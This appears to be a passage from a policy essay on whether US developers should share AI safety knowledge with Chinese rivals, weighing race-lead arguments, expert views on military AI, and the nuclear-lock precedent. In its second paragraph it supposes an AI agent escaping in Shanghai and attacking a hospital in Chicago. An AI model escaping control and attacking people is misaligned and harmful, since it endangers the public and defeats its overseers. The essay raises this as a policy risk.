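People who oppose sharing argue that the United States is safest when it is well ahead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying "We must stay ahead" because the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American developers to remain at the frontier. On a stricter version of this view, any help to a rival is a loss, because a safety method can make the rival's model more useful, a test can show its engineers what to improve, and a warning can save them from a serious mistake.

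Supporters of sharing reply that an accident in one country can harm people in another. An AI agent that escapes in Shanghai could attack a hospital in Chicago as easily as a hospital in Beijing. Americans can also download Chinese open-weight models, so they benefit when those models have better safeguards, unless someone removes them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders would rely on machine recommendations in wartime, and AI mistakes would keep killing people until a catastrophe forced a change. He added that nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. It is therefore more certain that accidents threaten everyone through cyberattacks, which have already happened, than through war.

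The race models discussed earlier give each side some support, depending on how much a small lead affects who wins. But those models are about capability, and much safety knowledge adds very little to capability. Bessent himself separated the two questions, saying that competition had nothing to do with the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations.

Permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, are an unusually favourable precedent for sharing safety knowledge because they don't make a bomb more powerful. AI has a few equivalents, such as a warning that a test environment is connected to the internet. There is a stronger case for withholding a method like RLHF, which also makes models more useful, from a rival. Developers may not need a diplomatic channel to share the simplest warnings, because they can publish them. For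 example, Moonshot and DeepSeek could read OpenAI's July 21 post as soon as Anthropic could.
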